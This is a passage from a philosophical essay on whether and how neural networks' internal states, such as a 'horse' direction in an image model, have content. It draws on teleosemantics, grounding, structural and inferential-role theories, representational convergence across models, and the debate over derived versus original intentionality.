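All four theories need a process that keeps some things because of their effects. The usual one for neural networks is gradient descent. After each batch of examples, it changes every weight w, the strength of one connection, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Unlike natural selection, this process has no population, no offspring and no random mutation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses only the lack of random mutation and treats it as irrelevant, since both processes optimise something and so set a standard for what counts as normal. The lack of a population looks more serious, because without one, worse variants can't die out. It matters less if learning from feedback is enough to give a state a function, as Dretske and Shea hold.

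Gradient descent keeps weights rather than activations, since an activation exists only while the network processes a particular photograph. Teleosemantics faces the same problem with animals. Evolution selected the genes that build a frog's visual system, not any single firing in it, and each firing gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. A high score on φ would similarly get its function from the weights that compute φ and the weights that use it.

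It is less obvious that training selects φ for anything in particular. A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue by John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, asked whether there is any pressure on individual components. Calculus gives part of the answer. Let a be the score φᵀh(x). The part of a weight's gradient that passes through φ is

∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂w

If a higher score on a photograph of a horse would lower the loss, the update pushes the score up, so training responds to what φ contributes.

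How much a change in φ affects the loss, though, depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the later layers also use a direction for horns, and output "cow" whenever both directions are active. Then φ's response to cows does not raise the loss, ∂L/∂a is close to zero for those photographs, and training does not remove the response. The same reader pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to horses, night cows, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. So φ may have a function that no human language has a word for.

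Developers also change a language model's objective partway through training. They first train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text, then fine-tune it, often using people's ratings of its answers. A direction may serve both objectives, as feathers probably kept animals warm before helping them fly. We would then have to decide whether the direction's function comes from the original selection or the most recent one.

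Suppose pre-training built a direction that helped predict what people write about horses, and fine-tuning for accuracy barely changed it. The direction may already have been as useful as it could be for giving accurate answers, or the fine-tuning examples may never have involved horses. The gradient is close to zero in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the direction and measuring the fine-tuning loss, which will rise only if the direction was useful. If the loss rises, fine-tuning may have given the direction a new function, and so a new content, without changing what activates it.

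### Text or the world

A language model trained only on text never encounters the things the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how its internal vectors could be about anything except patterns in language. They discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

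Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. According to the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a state is grounded in this sense only if it stands in a suitable causal or informational relation to the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

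Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People who had seen horses wrote much of the text about horses, so a model that learns from that text has a causal link to horses. People also know about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of instruments, books and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from people in depending entirely on such chains.

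Their clearest case for selection is fine-tuning. If developers reward accurate answers, states that help the model give them will tend to persist, and accuracy depends on the world. They are more tentative about pre-training, where their best examples are board-game models such as Othello-GPT, whose internal states track the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* makes the related suggestion that representing the world may be a means to predicting text, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. The frog offers some support. Its detector helps it survive and reproduce, but nobody concludes that the detector represents reproduction.

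Board games are a favourable case, however, because the moves completely determine the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares the rules of Othello to a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Novels are a harder case because, during pre-training, a state that tracks whether a story contains a horse is as useful as one that tracks whether a news report does, even though the story's horse never existed. Pre-training therefore seems to select for tracking what a text describes, whether or not it is real. So Coelho Mollo and Millière are probably right to rely more on fine-tuning for accuracy, which rewards the model for telling fact from fiction.

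Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training a language model is real selection, but argues that it selects against text that doesn't suit the people who rate it. A frog, by contrast, goes hungry if it strikes at the wrong thing. On his view, the model's connection with the world therefore derives from the raters'. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

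We can put this objection in terms of probability. Once we know what a rater believes, whether the belief is true makes no further difference to the reward:

P(reward | belief, fact) = P(reward | belief)

If most raters believe a myth, fine-tuning will reward the model for repeating it. In the frog's case, by contrast, whether the speck is food affects selection, however the speck looks. A defender can reply that raters mostly believe what they do about horses because of what horses are like, so the facts still help to explain which states survive training. But then the defender has to explain why those states represent horses rather than what raters believe about horses, and Neander and Millikan already disagree about a similar choice for the frog.

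The objection is also weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers can train a model to write programs by running them against tests, and a program that crashes gets no reward even if a rater would have liked it. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models whose training links images and language to movements, so that some states persist because they help the robot achieve a result. But they don't think a camera or a body is enough. An image model without the right training history might represent only patterns of pixels.

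Cojocariu also imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. He concludes that its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. But the suggestion is bad because it is false of Mars, and if the model's states were about nothing outside text, it would be hard to say what they misrepresented. Similarly, a frog moved to a tank of pellets keeps striking at them, which Millikan treats as a standard case of misrepresentation. The Mars example does show that a model with fixed weights can't correct itself as the settlers do.

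*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It argues that if language models refer to things at all, they do so because human practices of referring have left traces in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. This view may be compatible with the account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, but it focuses on the relations between words that the model learned rather than on what training rewarded.

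Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's online summary, worried that their conditions for content are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune an oven's controller until its internal states guide the oven successfully, so the controller might have content too. Many teleosemanticists would accept this, since they already ascribe simple contents to bacteria. For them, content doesn't require understanding or a mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same explicitly.

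### A network without a history

In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by chance, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise anybody, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts.

Most teleosemantic theories also imply that Swampman's states have no content, because none of those states has a history of selection. Many critics see this as a reason to reject the theories, since Swampman would answer every question exactly as Davidson would have. Millikan and Neander accept the implication. They want to explain what content is in real organisms, as chemistry explains what water is, and they give little weight to intuitions about such an imaginary case.

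In the network version, two image models have exactly the same weights. Developers trained one on photographs of animals, while a random number generator produced the other's weights. Both models have the direction φ, and their weights are identical, so any given photograph gets the same φ score in both, and every probe and intervention gives the same result. On a strictly historical theory, φ represents horses in the trained model but represents nothing in the untrained one.

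Nobody will encounter a randomly generated twin of a trained model. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. At 16 bits per weight, the chance of drawing them all correctly is 1 in 2^16,000,000. A copy of a trained model, by contrast, has its weights because training gave them to the original, so it shares the original's history.

The case still shows that, on these theories, a complete description of a network's weights and activations does not determine its contents. Companies often release a model's weights without the training data, so a researcher studying such a model may have all the evidence about what φ does but almost none about what training kept it for. Before training, a direction in a random network may happen to respond slightly more to horses than to other animals, but on a historical theory it represents nothing until training keeps it for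 that response.

A network that came about by chance might acquire content later. On Shea's theory, further training could stabilise what the network does and so give it task functions. But if its weights never changed again and nobody kept it for working well, its behaviour would not have been stabilised.

Intuitions about coincidence conflict. Another reader of the dialogue about misrepresentation imagined a murder mystery that happens to describe a real murder exactly. Few people would say the novel was about that murder, and the reader concluded that a match counts as representation only if some process of optimisation produced it. Somebody who agrees about the novel but thinks that Swampman has thoughts needs to explain the difference. They could answer that Swampman, unlike the novel, can act on his states and correct them.

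### What training selected a vector for

Wentworth and Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, apply teleosemantics to interpretability. To find a network's horse vector, they argue, most methods look for one that is active if and only if there is a horse. But if the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, its horse vector will be active for that cow. A researcher may then conclude that the vector has several unrelated meanings, when it has only one and the network sometimes makes mistakes. To tell these possibilities apart, she would have to look at what training selected the vector for, as well as what activates it now. Wentworth adds that he doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but he takes it to show that the problem of misrepresentation isn't hopeless.

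A researcher with the training photographs and saved copies of the network could calculate, for each photograph, whether a higher score on φ would have raised or lowered the loss. If higher scores lowered the loss on horses and raised it on cows at night, training was pushing φ towards horses and away from cows, which supports the label "horse". She would first need to be sure that φ was part of the network. As one reader pointed out, a sparse autoencoder might produce a "cat" direction that also responds to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector doesn't. The response to raccoons would then be a measurement error rather than a misrepresentation by the network.

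The method doesn't help if the training set contained no cows at night, because then training never selected against φ's response to them. Another reader made the same point about brains and proposed looking at future selection. On this proposal, if a friend will tell you that the animal was a cow and you will then stop making the mistake, your detector is malfunctioning now. If the response will persist, you have a working detector for horses and for cows at night. It is odd for a state's content to depend on events that haven't happened yet, and a finished network that nobody trains further has no future selection.

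The method may also yield contents that people would not have thought of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien" because training differs so much from human experience. Training might have selected φ for something that helps with prediction but only roughly coincides with horses. If so, a researcher who considers "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would be comparing two wrong labels.

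Another reply doesn't appeal to selection. One reader argued that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If someone confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow, she was wrong. But if she thought brown hair and black and white patches were equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the neuron represented.

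On this view, φ can mean different things in two networks even if the same photographs activate it in both. Suppose training included night cows in the proportion found in the 10,000 photographs, and that nothing else in the network distinguishes them from horses. The network then minimizes its loss by giving "horse" a probability of about 0.91 and "cow" about 0.09 whenever φ is active, which is a reasonable prediction even when the animal is a cow. A network that never saw a night cow in training might give "horse" a probability of 0.99, and would then be confidently wrong about a night cow. Its loss on that photograph, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "cow", would be at least 4.6, compared with about 2.4 for the first network.

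Because this standard depends on what a network does now, it applies equally to the trained model and an identical one produced by chance. It also allows for errors that selection never penalized. But it would not count as errors some states that many people would call false. A model that correctly predicts the next sentence of a flat-earther's post has made a good prediction, even if that sentence is false. Petersen observes more generally that a language model that makes false statements may be doing well by its own standards.

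The account also needs the predictions to have content. A network produces only numbers, and a number has to count as a prediction that there is a horse in the photograph before it can be wrong about that. For the trained model, we could answer that training compared this number with the label "horse", but that answer relies on history again. The reader who proposed the view also mentioned expectations about how the animal would look from another angle and how it would react to a carrot. Perhaps a prediction is about a horse because of its connections to such expectations, in which case its content depends on how the network's states relate to one another now.

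## How structure and inferential role could fix content

A trained network and its randomly generated twin have identical connections, so their states relate to one another in the same ways. Some philosophers explain content in terms of these relations. On structural theories, a set of states represents a domain, such as a region of a country, when relations among the states mirror relations in the domain and the system uses the match. On inferential-role theories, a state's content depends on which other states it leads to. Both kinds of theory require looking at the rest of the network to tell what φ represents.

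### A map made of four vectors

Suppose that four cities stand at the corners of a rectangle that measures 400 km from west to east and 300 km from south to north. When a language model reads the name of one of them, two of its units take these values:

| City | Corner | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | South-west | (0, 0) |
| Barton | South-east | (4, 0) |
| Corfe | North-east | (4, 3) |
| Dunley | North-west | (0, 3) |

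The vectors for Ashby and Barton are 4 apart, those for Ashby and Dunley are 3 apart, and those for Ashby and Corfe are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. For every pair of cities, the distance between the vectors is the distance on the ground divided by 100 km. More generally, a set of vehicles corresponds to a domain if we can pair each vehicle v with a thing f(v) so that some relation R among the vehicles goes with some relation S among the things:

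R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂))

R and S can be quite different relations. For example, rats have place cells, neurons that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. The closer two places are to each other, the stronger the connection between their cells, even if the cells are far apart in the brain.

Robert Cummins, Nicholas Shea, and Gerard O'Brien with Jon Opie have all defended theories that rest on such matches. On these theories, a representation can be more or less wrong. If Dunley's vector were (0, 5), the map would put the city 200 km too far north. But the altered vectors would perfectly match some other set of places, so a theory has to explain why they are a bad map of these cities rather than a good map of those other places. Cummins and others do this by separating a representation's content from its target, which is whatever the system applies it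 to. A rat may use its map of an old maze to find its way through a new one. The map's content is the old maze and its target is the new one, so the rat goes wrong where the mazes differ.

### Why a match is not enough

There are 24 ways to pair the four vectors with the four cities, and four of them preserve every distance. If we rotate the map by 180 degrees, for example, the vectors for Ashby and Corfe swap cities, and so do those for Barton and Dunley. All the distances still match, so they don't determine which vector is about Ashby. A fifth city away from the rectangle's lines of symmetry would remove this ambiguity.

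It wouldn't limit the vectors to cities, though. The original four vectors also match four recipes for lemonade, with 0 or 4 spoons of sugar and 0 or 3 lemons, if we measure the difference between recipes the same way. They even match a sock, a violin, the Moon and the number 7. If we pair each of these with a vector and define the "gap" between two things as the distance between their vectors, the gaps match the distances by definition.

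We can also choose a different relation among the vectors, such as the order of their summed activations. The sums are 0, 4, 7 and 3, which puts the cities in the order Ashby, Dunley, Barton, Corfe. If the cities were founded in that order, the vectors match their ages as well as their positions. O'Brien and Opie require the relations among the vehicles to be physical, which excludes merely stipulated relations, but a network's activations stand in many physical relations.

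Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces this worry back at least to a 1928 article by Max Newman. Like most defenders of structural theories, Williams concludes that a match can ground content only if the system exploits it. Suppose someone asks the model whether Barton or Dunley is nearer to Ashby, and its later layers compare the distances 4 and 3 and answer "Dunley". The answer is right because the distances between the vectors match those on the ground. If Dunley's vector were (0, 5), the model would answer "Barton" and be wrong. The vectors match the lemonade recipes just as well, but that match doesn't help to explain any of the model's answers.

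The network therefore needs some operation that takes the relation as its input. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, finds one in attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare the vectors for different words and move information between them. They compare vectors by taking a dot product, which depends on how the vectors relate. Older recurrent networks compress a text into a single running vector and, according to Mallory, have no operation for computing relations between the vectors for different words. On his account, such a network could contain our four vectors at the right distances without representing the distances between the cities.

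### Word statistics as a rival

Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system must succeed because of the match. Distances in the activation space of a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might even use those activation distances, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

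Several studies have found that the structure of language models' activations matches structure in the world. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in BERT and two related models with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest. Williams points out that people's use of colour words may itself mirror the similarities between colours. If "turquoise" and "navy" occur in similar sentences, the model might rely on a match with these patterns of use, and the match with the colours would be a side effect.

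There is some evidence for causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that, when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a vector to the activations that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries shifted "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that the model may compute this vector as the offset from "France" to "Paris", in which case it uses a relation between vectors, but he calls this speculative.

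Whether a match explains success depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it, "Warsaw" would become a false answer but would remain the most likely next word. Williams follows Shea in using the history of training to determine which standard applies, so producing probable text counts as success unless fine-tuning has made truth part of the task. On this version of the theory, the random twin again has no content, although its structure is the same.

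Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the facts or the statistics of words and seeing which change helps more. This works only where the facts and the statistics differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct position. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them towards it helped slightly. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although neither of their models had been fine-tuned on human feedback, and they didn't test adjustments that fit the statistics of words. Until someone compares the two kinds of adjustment, the match with real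 places remains a candidate for what the model exploits.

### Content from inference

Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, work best for logical words. Anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer A and may infer B, and anyone who accepts A and accepts B may infer "A and B". There is no object for "and" to refer to, so a symbol plausibly means "and" because people use it according to these rules.

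Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, extend this idea to ordinary words. People who know what a postage stamp is would also recognise stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or pheromones that intelligent ants use as stamps, though nobody considered all these cases when learning the word. The stamps share a role, in that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to something so that someone will deliver it. Similarly, most people who understand F = ma can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how the terms constrain one another.

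If role determines meaning, a researcher has to find out what a model's internal states mean by examining how they relate to each other, and can't find it out from the model's architecture, training data or objective. This is almost the opposite of the approach that follows from teleosemantics. φ would represent horses because it makes states for saddles, hooves and neighing more likely, and because a state for "animal" follows from it. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people whose thoughts have those roles wrote it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon.

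Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is about similarity, which is weaker than inference. They cite many studies in which distances between a model's word vectors agree with people's judgements of similarity. But as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual-role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from what. "Hot" and "cold" may have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, even though being hot rules out being cold. Their other evidence, that models solve some unfamiliar logic problems, is more relevant, but solving a problem doesn't show which internal states the model used.

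It is also difficult to decide which transitions count. Someone who believes that horses eat fish makes different inferences about horses from the rest of us, but she seems to have a false belief about horses rather than a belief about something else. If every transition contributes to content, almost no two people share a concept, and no inference can be a mistake, because each one helps determine the concept. Piantadosi and Hill accept that content changes by degrees. When people learned that water is H₂O, they enriched a concept that already had some meaning. Allowing for degrees makes small differences between people less worrying, but it doesn't distinguish the transitions that fix meaning from errors.

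### Role and reference

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water" but referred to different liquids. So inferential role, at least if it includes only relations among internal states, doesn't determine what a word refers to. Likewise, the inferences that the octopus on the telegraph cable makes with the word "coconut" don't determine that the word refers to coconuts.

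*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on an inferentialist account, meaning requires some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion and holds that even the word "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that many meaningful terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. That seems right for "perpetual motion machine" but is less helpful for "horse". φ can be wrong about a photograph of a cow only if its content includes something about which animals it applies to.

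A better reply combines role with information. In the four-city example, suppose that photographs of Ashby's cathedral also activate the vector (0, 0), which ties that vector to Ashby. Only one of the four pairings that preserve the distances matches (0, 0) with Ashby, so the distances now determine which vector goes with each of the other three cities. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that something like this works in practice. Patel and Pavlick found that a few examples connecting words to a simple world were enough for language models to align the rest of their structure with it. The tie could also be indirect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model may inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, as we can refer to Peano without having met him.

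The combined theory can also help rule out "horse or cow at night", the content that information alone favoured. If φ raises the network's predictions of saddles and neighing but not of milk or horns, its role fits horses much better than cows at night. But if training included many cows at night, φ might lead to predictions compatible with both animals, and its role would then fit the disjunction. A small image model that only names animals might have no states for saddles, and the role of φ in it would be little more than a link to the answer "horse".

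### How much structure alone can settle

Irregular structure may need less help from information to fix content. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tests this on networks that classify handwritten digits. It defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once R is known. For an output neuron that stands for one of ten digits, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if R gives no clue to which digit it is, and 0 if R determines the digit.

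Lässig trained 1,000 networks to classify digits by the standard method and 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switched off 20% of the hidden units during training. For each network, he calculated how similar the ten output neurons' incoming weights were to one another. He averaged these similarities over five networks whose neurons he had labelled. He then took ten other networks, hid the order of their neurons, and searched all 3,628,800 possible orderings of each for the one that best matched the average. This identified every neuron correctly in the dropout networks but only 38% in the standard ones, where guessing would identify 10%, although the two kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

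The number of neurons mattered too, and accuracy relative to chance rose with each one Lässig added. With only two, the method did no better than chance, because a is as similar to b as b is to a. Similarly, we can't work out which of two cities is which from the distance between them. In a separate test on the input neurons, a trained decoder estimated how far each neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates explained 84% of the variation in distance in the standard networks and about 70% in the dropout networks.

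Lässig argues that his methods discover content in the networks rather than impose it. They discover a structure that different networks share, but the names of the digits came from the five labelled networks. Without those labels, the search could have matched a neuron in one network to its counterpart in another, but it could not have found that both stood for 4. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity given a context, including the fact that the networks were trained on digits. A classifier distinguished, with 99.8% accuracy, dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, which he takes as a sign that structure might supply the context as well. But that classifier also learned from networks whose training data he knew.

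### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Lässig compared small networks that had learned the same task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared large models that had learned from different kinds of data, such as text and images. They describe a model f by its kernel, which gives the similarity of every pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

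The angle brackets stand for the dot product of two vectors, as in the score φᵀh(x). Two models are aligned if their kernels agree on corresponding inputs. For example, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in a text model as photographs of the two fruits are in an image model.

Their main alignment measure uses only nearest neighbours. For each input, one lists the k most similar inputs according to each model and finds the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions over all inputs. In the four-city example with k = 1, each city's nearest neighbour on the ground, 300 km away, is also its nearest neighbour in activation space, so the score is the maximum of 1. It would still be 1 if the model stretched the rectangle to 40 by 3, which would put Barton 4,000 km from Ashby.

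*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks were also more alike. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, better language models aligned more closely with vision models, although many of the models had learned from only text or only images. Huh and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", because text and images are both projections of the same world. They also prove that, in an idealised world, certain learners end up with a kernel that equals the pointwise mutual information of the underlying events, plus a constant:

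PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information is high when two events occur together more often than they would by chance. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models might look more alike than they are. Larger models are usually wider, and some alignment measures give higher scores to wider vectors even when the vectors are unrelated. For centred kernel alignment, which compares all pairs of inputs at once, this chance score grows roughly as d/n for d dimensions and n inputs. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Larger models also have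 more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gets better by chance as the number of pairs grows.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each picture had a random caption, and recalculated the score many times. When they were looking for the best pair of layers, they repeated that search for every shuffle. They then set a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s, whose maximum is 1:

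calibrated score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for instance, the calibrated score is 0.20. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour similarity, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

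So the main finding that Huh and colleagues relied on still holds, but it supports less than they claimed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make a similar point by ordering the possible criteria for alignment, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the agreement claimed by the Platonic hypothesis at the top. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours, which falls substantially when the test uses millions of inputs instead of about a thousand. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a horse photograph may be the only other farm animal, and two models can agree on that without agreeing about much else.

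Even perfect alignment would leave the question of content open. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that the mathematics is purely relational, and that the kernel in the idealised proof is a statistic about which events occur together. Landau and Keren object to the claim about reality and consider the evidence compatible with a weaker claim, that models only develop similar useful structures. On their view, the disjunction problem separates the two claims, and alignment can't solve it.

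Landau and Keren take Gröger and colleagues' results to show that this problem has practical consequences, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. But chance matches and disjunctions are different problems. Shuffling the captions removes similarity that would appear between unrelated models, whereas φ responds to cows at night because they look like horses, not by chance. Two independently trained models might both place cows at night among the horses, and their agreement would pass any shuffle test.

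The more useful part of Landau and Keren's argument is therefore their proposal to study what activations do in a particular task, including how later parts of the network use them. On Shea's theory, too, the response to a cow at night is an error only relative to a task, so two models with identical activations could still differ in what they represent.

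## Whether the content is the network's own or its interpreters'

People usually decide what a network's task is. If φ's response to a cow at night is an error only relative to a task, then φ may get its content from the people who set the task, or from the researcher who labelled φ. Philosophers call such content derived. A red octagon, for example, means "stop" because road authorities decided that it would and drivers know about the decision. Original content doesn't depend on an interpreter or a convention. A driver's thought that she has to stop seems to have original content, because nobody needs to decide what the thought is about.

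### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that computers have only derived content. He imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rulebook lists in reply. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he wouldn't understand any Chinese, and the characters would mean something only to the people outside.

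John Haugeland, in *Semantic Engines* (1981), compared a computer's symbols to writing and smoke signals, which borrow their meaning from people. He presented this as an objection that supporters of artificial intelligence had to answer, and not as a proof that no machine could have original content. The argument has four steps:

1. A computer changes its symbols according to their physical form.
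2. The form of a symbol doesn't determine what it is about.
3. So if a computer's symbols are about anything, something else must make them so.
4. Only the people who program and use the computer could do that.

Informational and teleosemantic theorists can accept the first three steps, but they reject the fourth, because the causes of a state or its training history could also give it content. Searle considered a version of this reply, in which engineers put the computer inside a robot with a camera, so that things in the world cause some of its symbols. He answered that the man in the room would just receive more shapes, without knowing that they came from a camera. That's true, but it shows only that the man doesn't know what the shapes are about. On informational and teleosemantic theories, the states of cells in a frog's visual system have content even though the cells don't know what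 they respond to.

### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between a system's own content and content that its interpreters assign. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes an American vending machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. It also enters Q for a metal slug of the right size and weight, which is an error because its makers built it to detect quarters. If a company then installs the machine in Panama because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight, Q comes to mean "quarter-balboa" and a US quarter would trigger it by mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

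Searle could agree with all of this, since a vending machine is an easy case of derived content. But Dennett claims that people are in the same position. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her hibernating body until then. She can't foresee what the robot will meet, so she designs it to form its own plans. If machines have only derived content, the robot's plans must derive theirs from her purposes. But natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. If the robot's origin rules out original content, so does ours, and natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could derive their content.

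The argument seems right about origins, but it doesn't show that interpreters are the source of content. People have bred sheepdogs for centuries to suit themselves, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a borrowed sense. Content that comes from natural selection is original by the definition above, because it needs no interpreter or convention. If gradient descent can give a network content in the same way, that content could be original too, even though people wrote the objective.

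Dennett's account of content involves an interpreter. Few people can predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, or even its code, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best predictive interpretation of this kind assigns to it. Nobody has to carry out the interpretation, and an interpreter who predicts badly is wrong, so nobody decides this content in the way that the authorities decide what a road sign means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies the view to language models and concludes that the main question is whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. The models' behaviour in games suggests that their outputs might be stable enough, but the evidence is not decisive.

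Dennett meant the stance for whole systems, but we can also ask which label for φ would predict best. *Real Patterns* (1991) ties the reality of a pattern to how much it shortens a description of the data, and the description can be rough if it also lists the exceptions. The label "horse" has 140 exceptions among the 10,000 photographs, and "horse or cow at night" has 60. Specifying the exceptions takes about 1,060 bits for the first label and about 525 for the second, so the longer label saves about 530 bits. Its extra words take only 128 bits, at 8 bits per character. With 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, the saving would be only about 50 bits, and "horse" would give the shorter description. The better label therefore depends on how many photographs the interpreter has to describe, which isn't a fact about the network. Dennett was willing to accept results like this, because he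 thought that two interpretations could trade simplicity against accuracy in different ways and that no further fact would make one of them right.

### Three meanings of "derived"

Someone who calls φ's content derived might mean that a researcher chose its label, that developers built the network for a purpose, or that the network inherited the content from people's words.

A researcher chose the label for φ, but she can't make φ mean something by choosing it. If she relabelled φ "teapot", it would still respond to horses, and her colleagues could show that she was wrong. By contrast, if road authorities decided that a red octagon meant "yield", and told drivers, it would mean "yield". The outputs in the image model's last layer are like road signs in this respect. Nobody decided what φ would stand for, but the developers did decide that, say, output 7 would stand for "horse" and output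 12 for "cow". If they had swapped the two before training, the outputs' meanings would have been swapped too.

A purpose changed the meaning of the vending machine's state in Panama, and we can move the image model to a new setting in the same way. Suppose a farmer who keeps cows but no horses uses the model to watch his field at night, and treats the answer "horse" as an alert that a cow is loose. Whenever φ is active there is a cow, which is why he keeps the model. By Dennett's reasoning φ now means "cow", although all the weights are the same. But the farmer has never heard of φ. He uses the model's answer, so φ could get its new content only by helping to produce that answer.

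Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also appeals to use. He thinks what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which its makers often establish. This allows for misuse as well as error. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model. But this claim concerns the whole model, and most of the directions inside it have no such norms. If a horse stable connected φ to an alarm for loose horses, the alarm would have derived content, but the researcher wanted to know what φ represented before anyone connected it to anything.

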